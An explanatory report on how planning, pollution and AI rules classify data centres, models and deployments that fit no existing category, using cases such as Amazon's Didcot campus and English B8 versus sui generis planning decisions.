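# How Regulators Classify AI Facilities and AI Deployments When Existing Categories Do Not Fit

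## What is a regulatory class, and what does it decide?

A regulatory class is a legal category that decides which rules apply to the things in it. Most regulation depends on such categories, because officials cannot write separate rules for every shop, factory or bank. In the United States, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve watches it more closely than a smaller one (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). A class's regime is the set of permits, duties and supervisors that come with it. The trigger is the feature that puts something in a class. If the trigger is a number, the threshold is the value at which the class changes.

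Companies now build data centres, train AI models and use those models in ways that the people who wrote the existing categories did not have in mind. Planning councils, environmental agencies, energy regulators and lawmakers must therefore decide which existing class a new facility, model or use belongs to, or whether it needs its own.

### One building, step by step

Amazon is developing a data centre campus on about 23 hectares of a former coal power station at Didcot in Oxfordshire. Its four buildings will house computers that cannot tolerate a power cut, so the plans include 129 standby generators, which will burn gas oil or a substitute made from vegetable oil when the grid fails.

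Amazon began by applying to the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England. Its application listed the number of generators, their fuel, their chimney heights and the hours they would run. The regulatory class did not depend on what the computers inside would be doing.

English law requires an environmental permit to burn fuel in an appliance with a rated thermal input of 50 megawatts (MW) or more. Thermal input is the heat content of the fuel an engine burns, which is more than double the electricity it produces. The largest generators at Didcot take in only 7.5 MW each, but the Environment Agency's *Permitting Decisions* (2026) treat all 129 generators as one plant of about 925 MW. If officials had counted each generator separately, the campus would have fallen outside the class.

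The class covers large combustion in general, and a power station's boilers would fall under the same entry. Because Amazon's generators are in this class, they need a permit from the Environment Agency, which supervises compliance. The agency accepted the application as complete in November 2025, asked for more information three times and issued the permit on 27 July 2026. Under the agency's *Permit with introductory note* (2026), Amazon may run the generators for no more than 500 hours a year in emergencies, and time counts towards the limit for the whole campus whenever at least one engine is running. Amazon must report those hours every year and tell the agency immediately if it breaches a condition.

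The class also determined which questions officials asked. Because this was a combustion permit, the agency modelled a 72-hour blackout with every generator running at full load. It found that nitrogen dioxide could exceed the short-term standard in the worst weather, but granted the permit because it thought such an event very unlikely while the grid stays reliable.

Planning officers use different categories for the same land. When the Vale of White Horse District Council (2021) considered an earlier data centre scheme there, it treated the use as Class B8, the class for warehouses. A data centre at Didcot can therefore be a warehouse in planning law and a large combustion plant in pollution law, with a different authority supervising it under each.

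### Descriptions, measurements and designations

*The Town and Country Planning (Use Classes) Order 1987* sorts land uses in England into groups called use classes. A change of use within one class does not count as development, so it normally needs no planning permission. A use belongs to Class B8 if it fits a description, which reads in full "Use for storage or as a distribution centre". Somebody has to judge whether a particular building fits that description, which is easy for a parcel depot and much harder for a hall full of computers.

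A measured quantity triggers the 50 MW line. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. For example, American workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs, and EU law treats an online platform as "very large" once it has 45 million monthly users in the bloc. For AI, a regulator might measure the developer's size, the resources spent on a model, the model's performance on a test, or the number of people who use it.

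A measurement leaves less room for argument than a description, although someone must still decide what to add together, as at Didcot. It is also crude, because most risks rise gradually while the class changes abruptly at a threshold, and the number is often a substitute for a danger that nobody can measure directly. The Environment Agency (2024) granted a permit to Colt's London data centre, which has thirteen generators and about 62 MW of thermal input. The site is in the same class as Didcot, which has about fifteen times the capacity, but it would have fallen outside that class with three fewer generators of average size.

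The third kind of trigger is designation, where an official with the power to do so places something in a class. *Data centres* (Hewitt, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, reports that the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. It has since named five AI Growth Zones, where data centres will get faster grid connections and cheaper energy. Designation lets officials weigh things that no single number captures, but the result depends heavily on who holds the power and what they choose to consider. Designation can also include a measurement. For example, an AI Growth Zone has to be capable of supporting more than 500 MW of data centres, but a place with that capacity is not a growth zone until ministers name it.

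### What happens to things that fit no class

Every scheme needs a way to handle things nobody foresaw. Anything that fits no other class goes into the residual class, whose default may be "allowed", "forbidden" or "decide case by case".

English councils judge a proposed use that belongs to no class on its own merits. Planners call such a use *sui generis*, Latin for "of its own kind". The 1987 Order expressly names theatres, launderettes, scrapyards and nightclubs as such uses, and any other use that matches none of the class descriptions also counts. An owner who wants to turn a warehouse into a theatre, for example, must normally apply to the council for planning permission.

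Amazon's permit lists the only activities Amazon may carry out, rather than the ones it may not. The permit's table allows the generators to run during a grid failure or a maintenance test. Selling electricity to the grid on a cold evening is not in the table, so Amazon may not do it, however harmless it might be, unless the agency changes the permit.

Many thresholds exempt whatever falls below them. For instance, American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are generally exempt from the record-keeping duties in federal wage law. A new kind of small firm can open without asking anyone whether those duties should cover it.

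The default determines who bears the burden until the law is updated. If the default is "allowed", the activity starts at once and the public carries any risk until someone writes a rule. If it is "forbidden", the developer has to wait, even if the risk is small. Deciding case by case lets officials respond to the facts, but it takes time, and two councils may reach different answers on similar buildings. The label on a data centre therefore matters a lot to its developer. The owner of an empty warehouse can normally switch to computing without applying for a change of use if the data centre belongs in B8, but normally has to apply if it is *sui generis*.

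### What an AI data centre is

Hewitt describes data centres as "warehouse-like facilities" for computing equipment, and sorts them by use and ownership. An organisation runs an enterprise data centre for itself, a co-location operator rents space to customers, and the big cloud companies build very large "hyperscale" sites. AI data centres specialise in the intense computing that AI development needs.

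Operators of AI data centres pack chips close together in tall cabinets called racks so that the chips can exchange data quickly. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, uses an Nvidia rack with 72 AI chips as its standard example. The rack is a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

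Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat into the air. Diesel generators provide backup power if the main supply fails.

An office server room does the same job on a small scale for the people in the building. Under the 1987 Order, a use that is ordinarily incidental to another does not count separately, so the server room shares the class of the office. This rule does not help classify a data centre, because computing is the building's main use. The largest AI site also now has roughly 20,000 times the capacity of a server room with five ordinary racks, which would draw about 50 kilowatts.

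The confusion with warehouses is more understandable, since both are big, plain sheds with few people in them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for finding AI data centres in satellite images relies on cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Data centres employ few people for the money invested in them. JLARC, the audit body of Virginia's legislature, reported in 2024 that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres) may have around 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. A £10 billion campus planned at Blyth in Northumberland, with up to ten data centres, should create 400 permanent jobs on site.

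Engineers usually measure the size of AI facilities by power rather than floor area. Rated IT load is the electrical power that the computing equipment is designed to draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts total facility power, which includes those overheads, 20 to 50 per cent higher. A figure in megawatts can refer to either of these or to the thermal input of the generators, and comparing one site's IT load with another's thermal input is meaningless.

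AI sites range from under 50 MW of IT power to over 1,000 MW. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, as the largest in operation in November 2026. Its capacity is about 1,037 MW, compared with the 800 MW or so that the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, more than the roughly 2,000 MW capacity of all UK data centres today. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A data centre able to train or run the most capable models is sometimes called a frontier compute facility, a working term with no settled legal meaning.

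### Regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is the time between the arrival of a new activity and the application of rules made for it. Ark, a British data centre operator, mentions in a permit application that it consulted the Environment Agency before "permitting regulations being extended to data centre operations", so the industry was running generators before the agency brought them into the permit system. Colt's London site opened in 2001, and Colt applied for its permit in 2022. Some of those 21 years may not be lag, because according to HDR's *Non-tech summary* (2022) of the application, the generators' capacity "will exceed" 50 MW, which suggests that the site only later became large enough for the combustion class. On a strict reading the lag has not ended, because that class was not made for data centres. The UK still has no industrial classification for data centres, and Hewitt notes that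 this makes their economic impact hard to identify.

Regulatory lag matters more when the regulated activity grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the IT power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, if a rule takes twenty months to go from proposal to force, the largest site will have four times as much IT power when the rule takes effect as when it was proposed. Construction is also quick. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from breaking ground to reaching a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total facility power.

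### The facility, the model and the deployment

Rules about AI may apply to the facility, the model or the deployment. The facility is the physical site, including its buildings, power supply and cooling. The model is the software that training produces, a very large set of numbers that its developer can copy and run at other sites. The deployment is the use of the model by a particular person or organisation for a particular purpose.

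Different companies often control an AI facility and the AI deployments that depend on it. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Anthropic's own customers then decide what to do with its models. An air-quality regulator with a complaint about the site's generators would go to the owner, who may know little about the models running there. Outsiders often cannot find out which AI company is renting a given building, or how much of it.

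The same model can also fall into a mild class in one deployment and a strict class in another. A shop may use it to draft advertisements while an employer uses it to rank job applicants. The facility and the model are the same in both cases, but a mistake in the ranking can deny someone a job.

For models, lawmakers have mostly used training compute as the trigger. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to make a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro, at 38 trillion operations a second, would take around 400,000 years to do the same work, even if it had enough memory.

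The total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a computer works. The two are related in the same way as distance and speed. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would manage about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s when complete, so at its theoretical top speed it could do the arithmetic used to train Grok 4 in about three days. The cluster that probably trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have needed about two years. Real training runs are slower because chips seldom reach their top speed. But a small facility that runs for long enough can reach the same total as a large one, so a threshold in FLOP can classify models but not the facilities that train them.

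## Why do fixed classes struggle with new activities?

Drafters write a regulatory class before they have seen every activity it will need to cover. The drafters of England's 1987 use classes knew shops, offices and warehouses, but their wording also had to work for buildings nobody had designed yet. Legal scholars have studied this problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and their work explains why fixed classes go wrong and why governments keep making them.

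### Rules as generalisations

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) starts from the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. Lawmakers want only responsible people to drive, but they cannot easily test everyone's responsibility, so they use age as a stand-in. Because age matches responsibility only on average, the rule is over-inclusive, keeping some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive, allowing some reckless forty-year-olds to drive.

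An official who meets the careful fifteen-year-old could treat the age limit as a rule of thumb and grant a licence, because the rule's purpose allows it. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. An official who refuses is treating the generalisation as "entrenched", meaning that it counts as a reason even where it produces the wrong result. Schauer argues that a rule exists only to the extent that officials treat its generalisation as entrenched. Any system of classes will therefore produce some misfits, because an official who corrected every bad result would be applying the purpose and not the class. Most real systems lie between these two approaches. In the legal systems Schauer knows best, a rule normally settles the matter, but a strong enough reason can override it.

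Even when a rule is carefully drafted and seems to match its purpose perfectly, cases can arise that its drafters could not have imagined. Philosophers call this feature of language open texture.

Officials also find it easier to narrow a rule than to widen one. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign narrows its rule if it admits a well-behaved guide dog and widens it if it turns away a bear. Both decisions serve the sign's purpose, but Schauer observes that a police officer or judge who widens a rule seems to claim more power than one who declines to apply it. The case for widening a rule depends largely on how deliberate the omission was. Lawyers sometimes presume that lawmakers who list some things mean to exclude the rest, but that presumption is weak for an activity that did not exist when the lawmakers wrote the list, because they cannot have considered it.

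### When a precise rule pays for itself

Lawmakers can avoid some of these errors by writing a standard instead of a rule. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, is set before anyone acts. A standard, such as "drive safely", gets most of its content afterwards, when an official or judge applies it to what somebody did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to gather the information and settle the details in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because every applicant has to work out what the words require and officials have to decide each case afresh.

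A regulator pays to write a rule once but saves money each time it is applied, so the choice between a rule and a standard depends heavily on the number of cases. Some invented numbers show how new kinds of facility affect that choice. Suppose a regulator can write either a precise rule for classifying computing facilities or a standard that tells officials to classify each one by its effects on the surrounding area. The rule costs £1,000,000 more to write and saves £20,000 per case. But it misclassifies any facility of a kind its drafters did not foresee, and each mistake costs £100,000. Officials using the standard classify those facilities correctly.

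If no facility is novel, the rule saves £20,000 a case and recovers its £1,000,000 drafting cost after 50 cases. If one facility in ten is novel, every ten cases save £200,000 but lose £100,000 through one mistake. The net saving falls to £10,000 a case, so the rule needs 100 cases to break even. If two in ten are novel, the two mistakes cost £200,000, which cancels the saving, and the rule never recovers its drafting cost.

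| Share of cases that are novel | Net saving per case | Cases needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £20,000 | 50 |
| 10% | £10,000 | 100 |
| 15% | £5,000 | 200 |
| 19% | £1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | £0 | Never |

The break-even number of cases is 1,000,000 divided by (20,000 − 100,000*p*), where *p* is the share of novel cases. A precise rule cannot recover its drafting cost once *p* reaches the saving per case divided by the cost of a mistake, here 20 per cent. Cheaper drafting does not change that threshold. It lets a government recover its money sooner in a settled field, but the government will still lose money on a precise rule in a field where one case in five is new.

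The model is biased towards the standard because it assumes that officials always judge novel cases correctly. If they got half of them wrong, and each mistake still cost £100,000, the rule's extra loss on a novel case would average £50,000, and the rule could be cheaper than the standard whenever novel cases made up less than 40 per cent of the total.

It also assumes that nobody amends the rule. Suppose that 20 per cent of cases are novel, and that after 50 cases the regulator spends £300,000 on a new class that deals with them. The rule is then £1,300,000 behind, but it saves the full £20,000 per case from then on and breaks even 65 cases later, at case 115. At ten cases a year, that would take more than eleven years, and the rule breaks even then only if no other new kind of facility appears in the meantime.

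Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can find out cheaply what it requires, but the sums above leave out that benefit. They also leave out bargaining. A developer knows its own costs better than the official does, and under a standard it can exaggerate them to win milder treatment. The totals also don't show who bears the losses. Neighbours bear most of the loss when a harmful facility is put in a mild class, while the developer bears it when a harmless one is put in a strict class.

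Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A regulator can write a rule with forty sub-classes, or apply a standard crudely by looking at one or two features. Adding detail to a rule helps only with distinctions its drafters thought of, so it does little for a kind of facility that nobody foresaw.

### How a class misfits a new thing

Many new technologies produce no litigation or legal scholarship. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) divides the legal problems that do arise into four kinds: a new activity may need its own law, people may be unsure how an existing rule applies to it, an existing rule may cover too much or too little in the new setting, or the rule may have become obsolete. In regulatory classes, these problems appear as several practical failures.

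Officials often force a new thing into the nearest old class. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had a framework for medical devices when computerised ones appeared, and it had to decide how to regulate them. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) uses the term "regulatory disruption" for cases where a product falls within an agency's jurisdiction but fits its existing framework poorly. Review before sale works better for a product that stays the same for years than for software, which its maker can change every week. *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, also by Cortez, reports that critics had told the agency for well over a decade that its framework was too inflexible for digital health products. The FDA eventually began to experiment with moving its scrutiny from before sale to after sale, and from individual products to the firms that make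 them.

A scheme leaves a gap when a new activity matches no class and is allowed by default. Gaps are hard to notice because nobody has to apply for permission, so officials never open a file. Data centres' standby generators once fell into such a gap.

When the default is "forbidden", not mentioning an activity works as a ban, as it does for selling electricity from Amazon's generators at Didcot. Such a ban is hard to argue against because there may be no judgement behind it, whereas a legislature that bans something openly has to give its reasons and take the blame.

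A class may also include activities that do little harm. The combustion class covers both Didcot's standby generators and power stations that burn fuel all year, so the Environment Agency capped the generators' hours in the permit. A broad class can therefore work reasonably well if officials can adjust the requirements for each case. If the duties are fixed for everyone in the class, a harmless applicant has to meet all of them or give up.

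The last failure occurs when developers redesign a system to suit a class. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper on AI regulation, Paz (2025) argues that firms will split a high-risk system into modules, rename it, move some of its functions to another organisation or country, or pass the risk on to its users. Each step can reduce the firm's legal duties without reducing the harm. Paz concludes that classification "reshapes" the reality it is supposed to describe, because firms design their systems around the categories. A system may also come to belong in a different class while its label stays the same, for instance when a customer starts using a harmless model in a chain of decisions about people's benefits.

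Paz reasons from the theory of complex systems, which does not by itself establish how often firms redesign projects to escape a class. The evidence on bunching, where developers size projects just under a threshold, is more direct and comes from data centres. Redesign can also serve the regulator's purpose. If a class depends on measured emissions and a developer fits cleaner engines to escape it, emissions fall as the regulator intended. Redesign becomes a problem when the trigger is only loosely connected to the harm, because a developer can then avoid the trigger without reducing the harm.

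Paz goes further, arguing that finer categories and better risk scores cannot fix the method because harm comes from interactions between models, firms and institutions. Paz recommends that regulators instead map those interactions, simulate a policy's effects and revise the policy as firms adapt. This is useful advice for testing a rule, but regulators would still need classes. They would have to decide which companies must hand over information, and any general answer creates a class.

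### The pacing problem and the parts of lag

The "pacing problem" is the idea that technology changes faster than laws and regulations can. Law professor Gary Marchant set out the evidence for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, eds., 2011). He found steady exponential growth in computing power and similar gains in reading and making DNA, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react over recent decades. He traced much of the mismatch to laws that assume a static society.

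One of Marchant's examples involves no new technology. The US Congress tied the duties of places with smog to a particular standard for ozone, the main pollutant in smog, and did not provide for changes to that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to upgrade it periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the original duties unaltered would have been absurd. Anyone who thought about progress in the science could have foreseen this, so the fault lay in the drafting rather than the speed of events.

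"Lag" covers several delays with different causes. Regulators first have to notice the activity, which is difficult if it fits a permissive default or is missing from the available statistics. Someone also has to see that it matters. Cortez finds that regulatory inertia can be hard to break without an outside shock, usually a tragedy or other large failure.

Next, legislators or officials have to decide what to do. They gather evidence, consult, draft and negotiate, and opponents have their best chance to delay the process. Most proposals for faster rule-making address this stage.

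Putting a decision into force takes more time because companies need a chance to comply, and the regulator may have to hire engineers, write guidance and design application forms. A rule can be law for a year or more before it applies to anyone.

Finally, people may go to court over what the rule means or whether the regulator had the power to make it. A court can extend the lag by suspending the rule, and even a pending lawsuit can delay compliance, because companies hesitate to spend money on a rule that may be struck down. The Daily Economy's *Regulating Yesterday's Market* uses the US government's antitrust case against Google to show how much can change during litigation. The Justice Department sued in 2020, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 and the remedy followed in 2025. By then AI models had begun to change how people look for information online, and Mehta remarked that generative AI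 had "changed the course of this case". The Daily Economy presents this as a failure to keep pace, but the case also shows how a broad standard can adapt, since American competition law lets a judge take a new technology into account when choosing a remedy.

Separating these delays shows how much a reform can achieve. Suppose noticing a new activity takes 12 months, deciding on a rule 18, putting it into force 12 and litigating it 24, or 66 in total. A legislature that halves its deciding time shortens the total by only nine months. If it does so by cutting consultation, it may miss an objection that later wins in court, and the total could grow. Measured lags vary widely between fields, but in most, drafting the rule accounts for only part of the wait.

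### Collingridge's dilemma

Faster institutions would not solve the whole problem, because regulators who act early know little about a technology's effects. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it will need. By the time its harms are clear, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

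Before a region has any AI data centres, planners can choose where they go and what power supply they use, but have little idea how many will come or how noisy they will be. Ten years later planners know this, but the buildings and power lines are already in place and local tax income is coming in.

In the introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland calls the later stage "lock-in", when a technology is so closely connected to other economic and technical systems that significant change is difficult or impossible. Regulatory classes can be locked in too. Once lawyers, lenders and insurers have built their routines around treating a certain facility as a warehouse, anyone who wants a new class has to overcome their objections as well as the developer's.

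### The case for waiting

Some misfit may be worth tolerating while officials learn. In the break-even example, a regulator who waits until the field settles will write the rule when fewer cases are novel. Askland sets out a moderate version of this view, in which ordinary law deals with contracts, injuries and dangerous experiments from the start, and regulators turn to the technology itself only when it nears public use. Regulating too early also has drawbacks. Askland quotes a 2010 European Science Foundation report that found most scientists "overwhelmed" by the rules on storing and using human tissue in regenerative research.

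Askland nevertheless favours an early start, mainly because officials learn a subject more easily if they follow it from the beginning. A regulator who starts just before a product launch may delay the launch while catching up. Officials who understand a technology early may also persuade its designers to change it before the design becomes hard to alter.

Waiting can become an agency's policy without anyone choosing it. The legal scholar Tim Wu argued that an agency facing a disruptive product should avoid binding rules and rely on "threats", meaning guidance documents, warning letters and similar signals, which it can drop if it turns out to be wrong. Cortez tested the idea against history. The FDA took roughly this approach to medical device software in the late 1980s and kept it through a computer revolution, until the guidance was outdated and counterproductive. The Federal Communications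 Commission also began with threats for the internet, but soon added binding rules and enforcement. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that starting cautiously is less dangerous than having no date for ending the cautious approach. Cortez recommends that agencies worried about acting too soon experiment with the timing of rules and with other ways of enforcing them.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, proposes a middle course in which governments prepare to regulate but hold off for now, so that they can respond to a wide range of outcomes. The essay accepts that some harms from AI may be irreversible, but it objects to strict precaution because uncertainty about the risks gives little guidance on what to restrict, and because heavy rules may drive development to places with less oversight.

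A government loses more by waiting when it cannot undo the result. An employer can stop using a model to rank job applicants within a day, although the people it wrongly rejected may never find out. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights for anyone to copy. A data centre falls between these cases because officials can change its operating conditions later but are unlikely to move it.

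### Old law and predictable classes

Many scholars think it is misleading to describe law as losing a race with technology. Fairfield's *Runaway Technology* treats law as a kind of social technology for managing changes in behaviour, and argues that it can keep up and is often far ahead. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) criticises writing on the platform economy for ignoring the many innovations in history that briefly upset existing business models. Its examples run from the Model T car to Airbnb.

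A broad old law also has advantages over a new class made for one technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hurried lawmaking can make the law less durable and less general. A general law applies to everyone, whether or not politicians favour them. Defamation law, for instance, already covers false statements that damage a person's reputation, and the damage is much the same if a chatbot wrote the statement. Courts may still struggle to decide who published it, but that question is narrower than how to regulate chatbots.

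Stretching existing categories to cover new activities has limits, particularly when judges do it. Askland recalls a proposal by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi that courts rewrite outdated statutes. Calabresi did not trust agencies to do this because the companies they regulate could capture them. His proposal conflicts with the role of judges in most civil-law countries, and would strain public acceptance even where judges have more freedom.

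Fixed classes produce errors, but they also protect both developers and residents. A developer can check the class before buying land, and residents can read the same text and object if officials depart from it. Schauer sees rules largely as a way of allocating power, and thinks that people often overstate the case for them as a source of certainty. An official bound by a written class cannot quietly waive the rules for a favoured company or invent an obstacle for an unpopular one.

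This protection depends on officials applying a class as written, which is in tension with the argument that old law adapts well to new activities. Each time officials stretch a class to cover something new, its text becomes a poorer guide to the next decision. An applicant then has to know how officials have interpreted the class, and a large developer with experienced planning lawyers will find that out more easily than the people who live next to the site.

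## What happens when no land-use class describes a data centre?

England's Use Classes Order does not mention data centres, and neither do many American zoning codes. Local officials in both countries have had to choose between the nearest listed use and the residual class, and their choices have varied between councils.

### Storage, or something else

English planners have mostly argued over whether data centres belong in Class B8 (storage and distribution) or are *sui generis*. Data centres do not fit neatly into any class, according to *Data Centre Consenting in England and Wales*, a guide by the law firm CMS, which lists these two as the most common choices.

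The argument for B8 rests largely on a 2009 planning appeal at Magna Park. The inspector, who decided the appeal on the government's behalf, reasoned that a data centre was mainly for storing electronic data, and that although this was a fairly new form of storage, "it is nevertheless storage". *Planning for Data and Storage*, a note from the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building, reports that many councils relied directly on this reasoning and that many later decisions took it for granted.

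In November 2020 an officer at Wychavon District Council in Worcestershire concluded that a proposed data centre was *sui generis*, meaning that it fell outside the defined use classes. The officer reasoned that a firm keeping its own data in an off-site building is storing it, much as a B8 occupier stores goods. But a cloud company also lets many customers work on their data remotely, and it maintains and upgrades the systems they use, so it provides more than storage. The building's floor and entrances would also be a metre above the ground, so an ordinary warehouse operator was unlikely to be able to use it later.

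The barristers saw a weakness in the second step, because a building's design and potential for reuse should not decide what the current occupier is using the land for. They still preferred Wychavon's case-by-case approach to a blanket B8 label until the government changes the Order. Electricity demand is one reason to doubt the blanket label. A standard warehouse might need a supply of 2 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit close to the megawatt), while a data centre that Broxbourne council approved in 2019 needed 120 MVA.

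The word "storage" suits a data centre that holds files, but not one where thousands of chips spend weeks training an AI model. However, a data centre may bring less traffic than a typical warehouse, so a planning officer concerned mainly with lorries may accept B8, while one concerned with power and cooling probably won't.

In a report for the Greater London Authority, the engineering consultancy Buro Happold (2026) examined 42 London applications made since 1998 that gave a use class in their descriptions. Of these, 24 were under B8, 14 were *sui generis* and four were under old classes for offices and light industry. B8 became common only from the late 2000s, around the time of the Magna Park decision. The sample is small and leaves out applications that did not state a class.

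Ministers' appeal decisions have not settled which use class a data centre belongs to. In 2023 the Secretary of State refused permission for a data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire, and CMS noted that the decision neither questioned nor analysed the B8 label. In June 2026 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (2026) decided an appeal in Slough over what it called a "Data Centre (Use Class B8)". Buro Happold points out that the Order has no data centre sub-class within B8, and that councils have to assess the use itself rather than the applicant's name for it.

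### What turns on the class

Under the B8 label, the owner of an empty warehouse can turn it into a data centre without a change-of-use application, but this advantage is shrinking. Several of London's data centres opened in existing warehouses and commercial buildings without a full planning application, but Buro Happold expects few new ones to do so. Modern operators need purpose-built halls or major alterations for cooling and backup power, and work on that scale usually needs permission whatever the use class.

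For a new building, the label matters more because of existing permissions and policies. A council may have given a business park outline permission, which settles the principle of development and leaves the details for later. If that permission covers B8 floorspace and a data centre counts as B8, the developer may only have to submit the details. If the data centre is *sui generis*, the developer may have to seek full permission, which typically takes 18 to 24 months or longer for a London data centre.

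Local plans also use the classes, and planners usually count B8 as an "employment" use, which steers data centres towards land set aside for jobs. Elliot Dommett, a planner who works on data centre projects, argues that this gives councils little reason to plan for them, because they employ few people for their size. He would treat them as infrastructure instead. Broxbourne council expected few jobs from a data centre there and negotiated contributions worth millions of pounds to other business schemes before granting permission.

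The B8 label also makes data centres compete with warehouses for industrial land, which is scarce in London. Only 3.9 per cent of it was vacant in 2020, and data centre developers may be able to outbid other users. The planning consultancy Turley (2026) reports that the new draft of the London Plan, the Mayor's planning strategy, supports B8 uses on protected industrial land but explicitly excludes data centres. B8 classification would therefore not help a data centre developer on that land.

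A building's use class can also affect how much a developer owes. English councils may charge developers a levy on floorspace, and a developer can deduct existing floorspace that has recently been in lawful use. One council demanded the levy from the owner of a former data centre who had permission to turn it into a food factory. The council said that the building had been vacant and that its lawful use was the old office class, B1. The owner said that it had been in use and was in Class B8. In the Valuation Office Agency's *Appeal Decision* (2023), a surveyor agreed with the owner on both points and reduced the levy to zero. On the class, the surveyor relied mainly on the council's own planning permission, which described the building as a "former data centre (Class B8)", and did not analyse what happens in a data centre.

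Deciding that a data centre is the main use also determines how planners treat its equipment. A generating station of more than 50 MW needs consent from the national government. A scheme at Didcot included 76 diesel generators with a combined output of about 200 MW, but the planning officer decided that the council could still handle the application because the generators were "ancillary plant" for emergencies. In Newport, Wales, an officer reasoned that the generators would serve different floors and so were not a single station. The barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building thought this argument unnecessary, because a High Court judge had ruled in 2013 that a project falls under the national regime only if the whole of it matches the listed description. Pollution officials applied a different test to Amazon's later Didcot campus and counted its generators as one large combustion plant.

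### The minister's answers

In March 2026 an MP asked the government which use class a data centre belongs to, and whether an office needs permission to become one. Matthew Pennycook, the minister responsible for planning, replied that the class would "depend on the individual circumstances of the case". He added that turning an office into a data centre would generally need a planning application.

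Pennycook could answer the second part of the question without settling the first. Offices are now in Class E, so changing to either B8 or a *sui generis* use would take the building out of that class. The question did not cover the harder case of a warehouse, where the two labels give opposite results. In April an MP asked Pennycook whether he would amend the law to make the classes clearer, and he replied that his department had no plans to do so.

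There are reasons to leave the matter open. Wychavon's officer showed that a single firm's off-site store and a cloud company's hall can differ in what their operators do, and a council can take account of such differences if it judges each case. Most large new sites need planning permission anyway, so officials will examine their noise, appearance and power supply under either classification. WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) also explains that, since January 2026, developers of nationally significant projects have been able to seek consent from the national government instead.

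A new class covering all data centres could also have the unwanted side effect of letting an owner switch from renting out cabinets to training AI models without applying for a change of use. The owner would still need permission for major building work. This would matter more often if drafters put smaller and more varied uses in one class.

CMS warns that uncertainty about a data centre's use class complicates both planning applications and the purchase of existing sites, since a buyer may not know which uses are lawful. Two London boroughs may also treat similar proposals differently. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the Mayor, wants the government to create a separate use class because data centres put pressure on local electricity grids (*Data centres delay housing delivery*). Its committee thinks a separate class would allow clearer planning for their energy demands.

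A use class alone cannot limit how much electricity data centres use, because it only determines which changes of use need no planning permission. A class for data centres could make them easier to identify and write policies for, but the Mayor's draft plan shows that a planning authority can already write a policy that names them.

The government could also add data centres to the uses that the Order names as *sui generis*, alongside theatres and launderettes. That would settle whether a data centre counts as a warehouse, and any change to or from a data centre would normally need permission. A server room that only supports an office would still share the office's class. Warehouse owners would lose the freedom they may now have to convert to data centres without permission, and some developers could no longer rely on outline permission for B8 floorspace to build them. The change would make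 little difference to a large purpose-built campus, so the case for clarification is strongest for conversions and business parks.

### Local development orders

A council can avoid the use classes on a particular site by making a local development order, which grants planning permission in advance for the types of development it describes. The council can define a data centre in its own words and set limits on, for example, height or floorspace. A developer whose building fits the order's description does not have to show that it is "storage".

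Havering, in east London, published a draft order in March 2026 for a campus at North Ockendon. Havering Council's *Havering Local Planning Authority (LPA) opens consultation on proposed LDO* (2026) describes several data centre buildings, an indoor horticultural facility, an ecology park and a visitor centre. Havering Council's *East Havering Data Centre consultation* (2026) adds a district heating network. No use class covers this combination, but a single order can permit all of it. Early plans were for about 600 MVA, 300 times the supply of the standard warehouse in the barristers' comparison.

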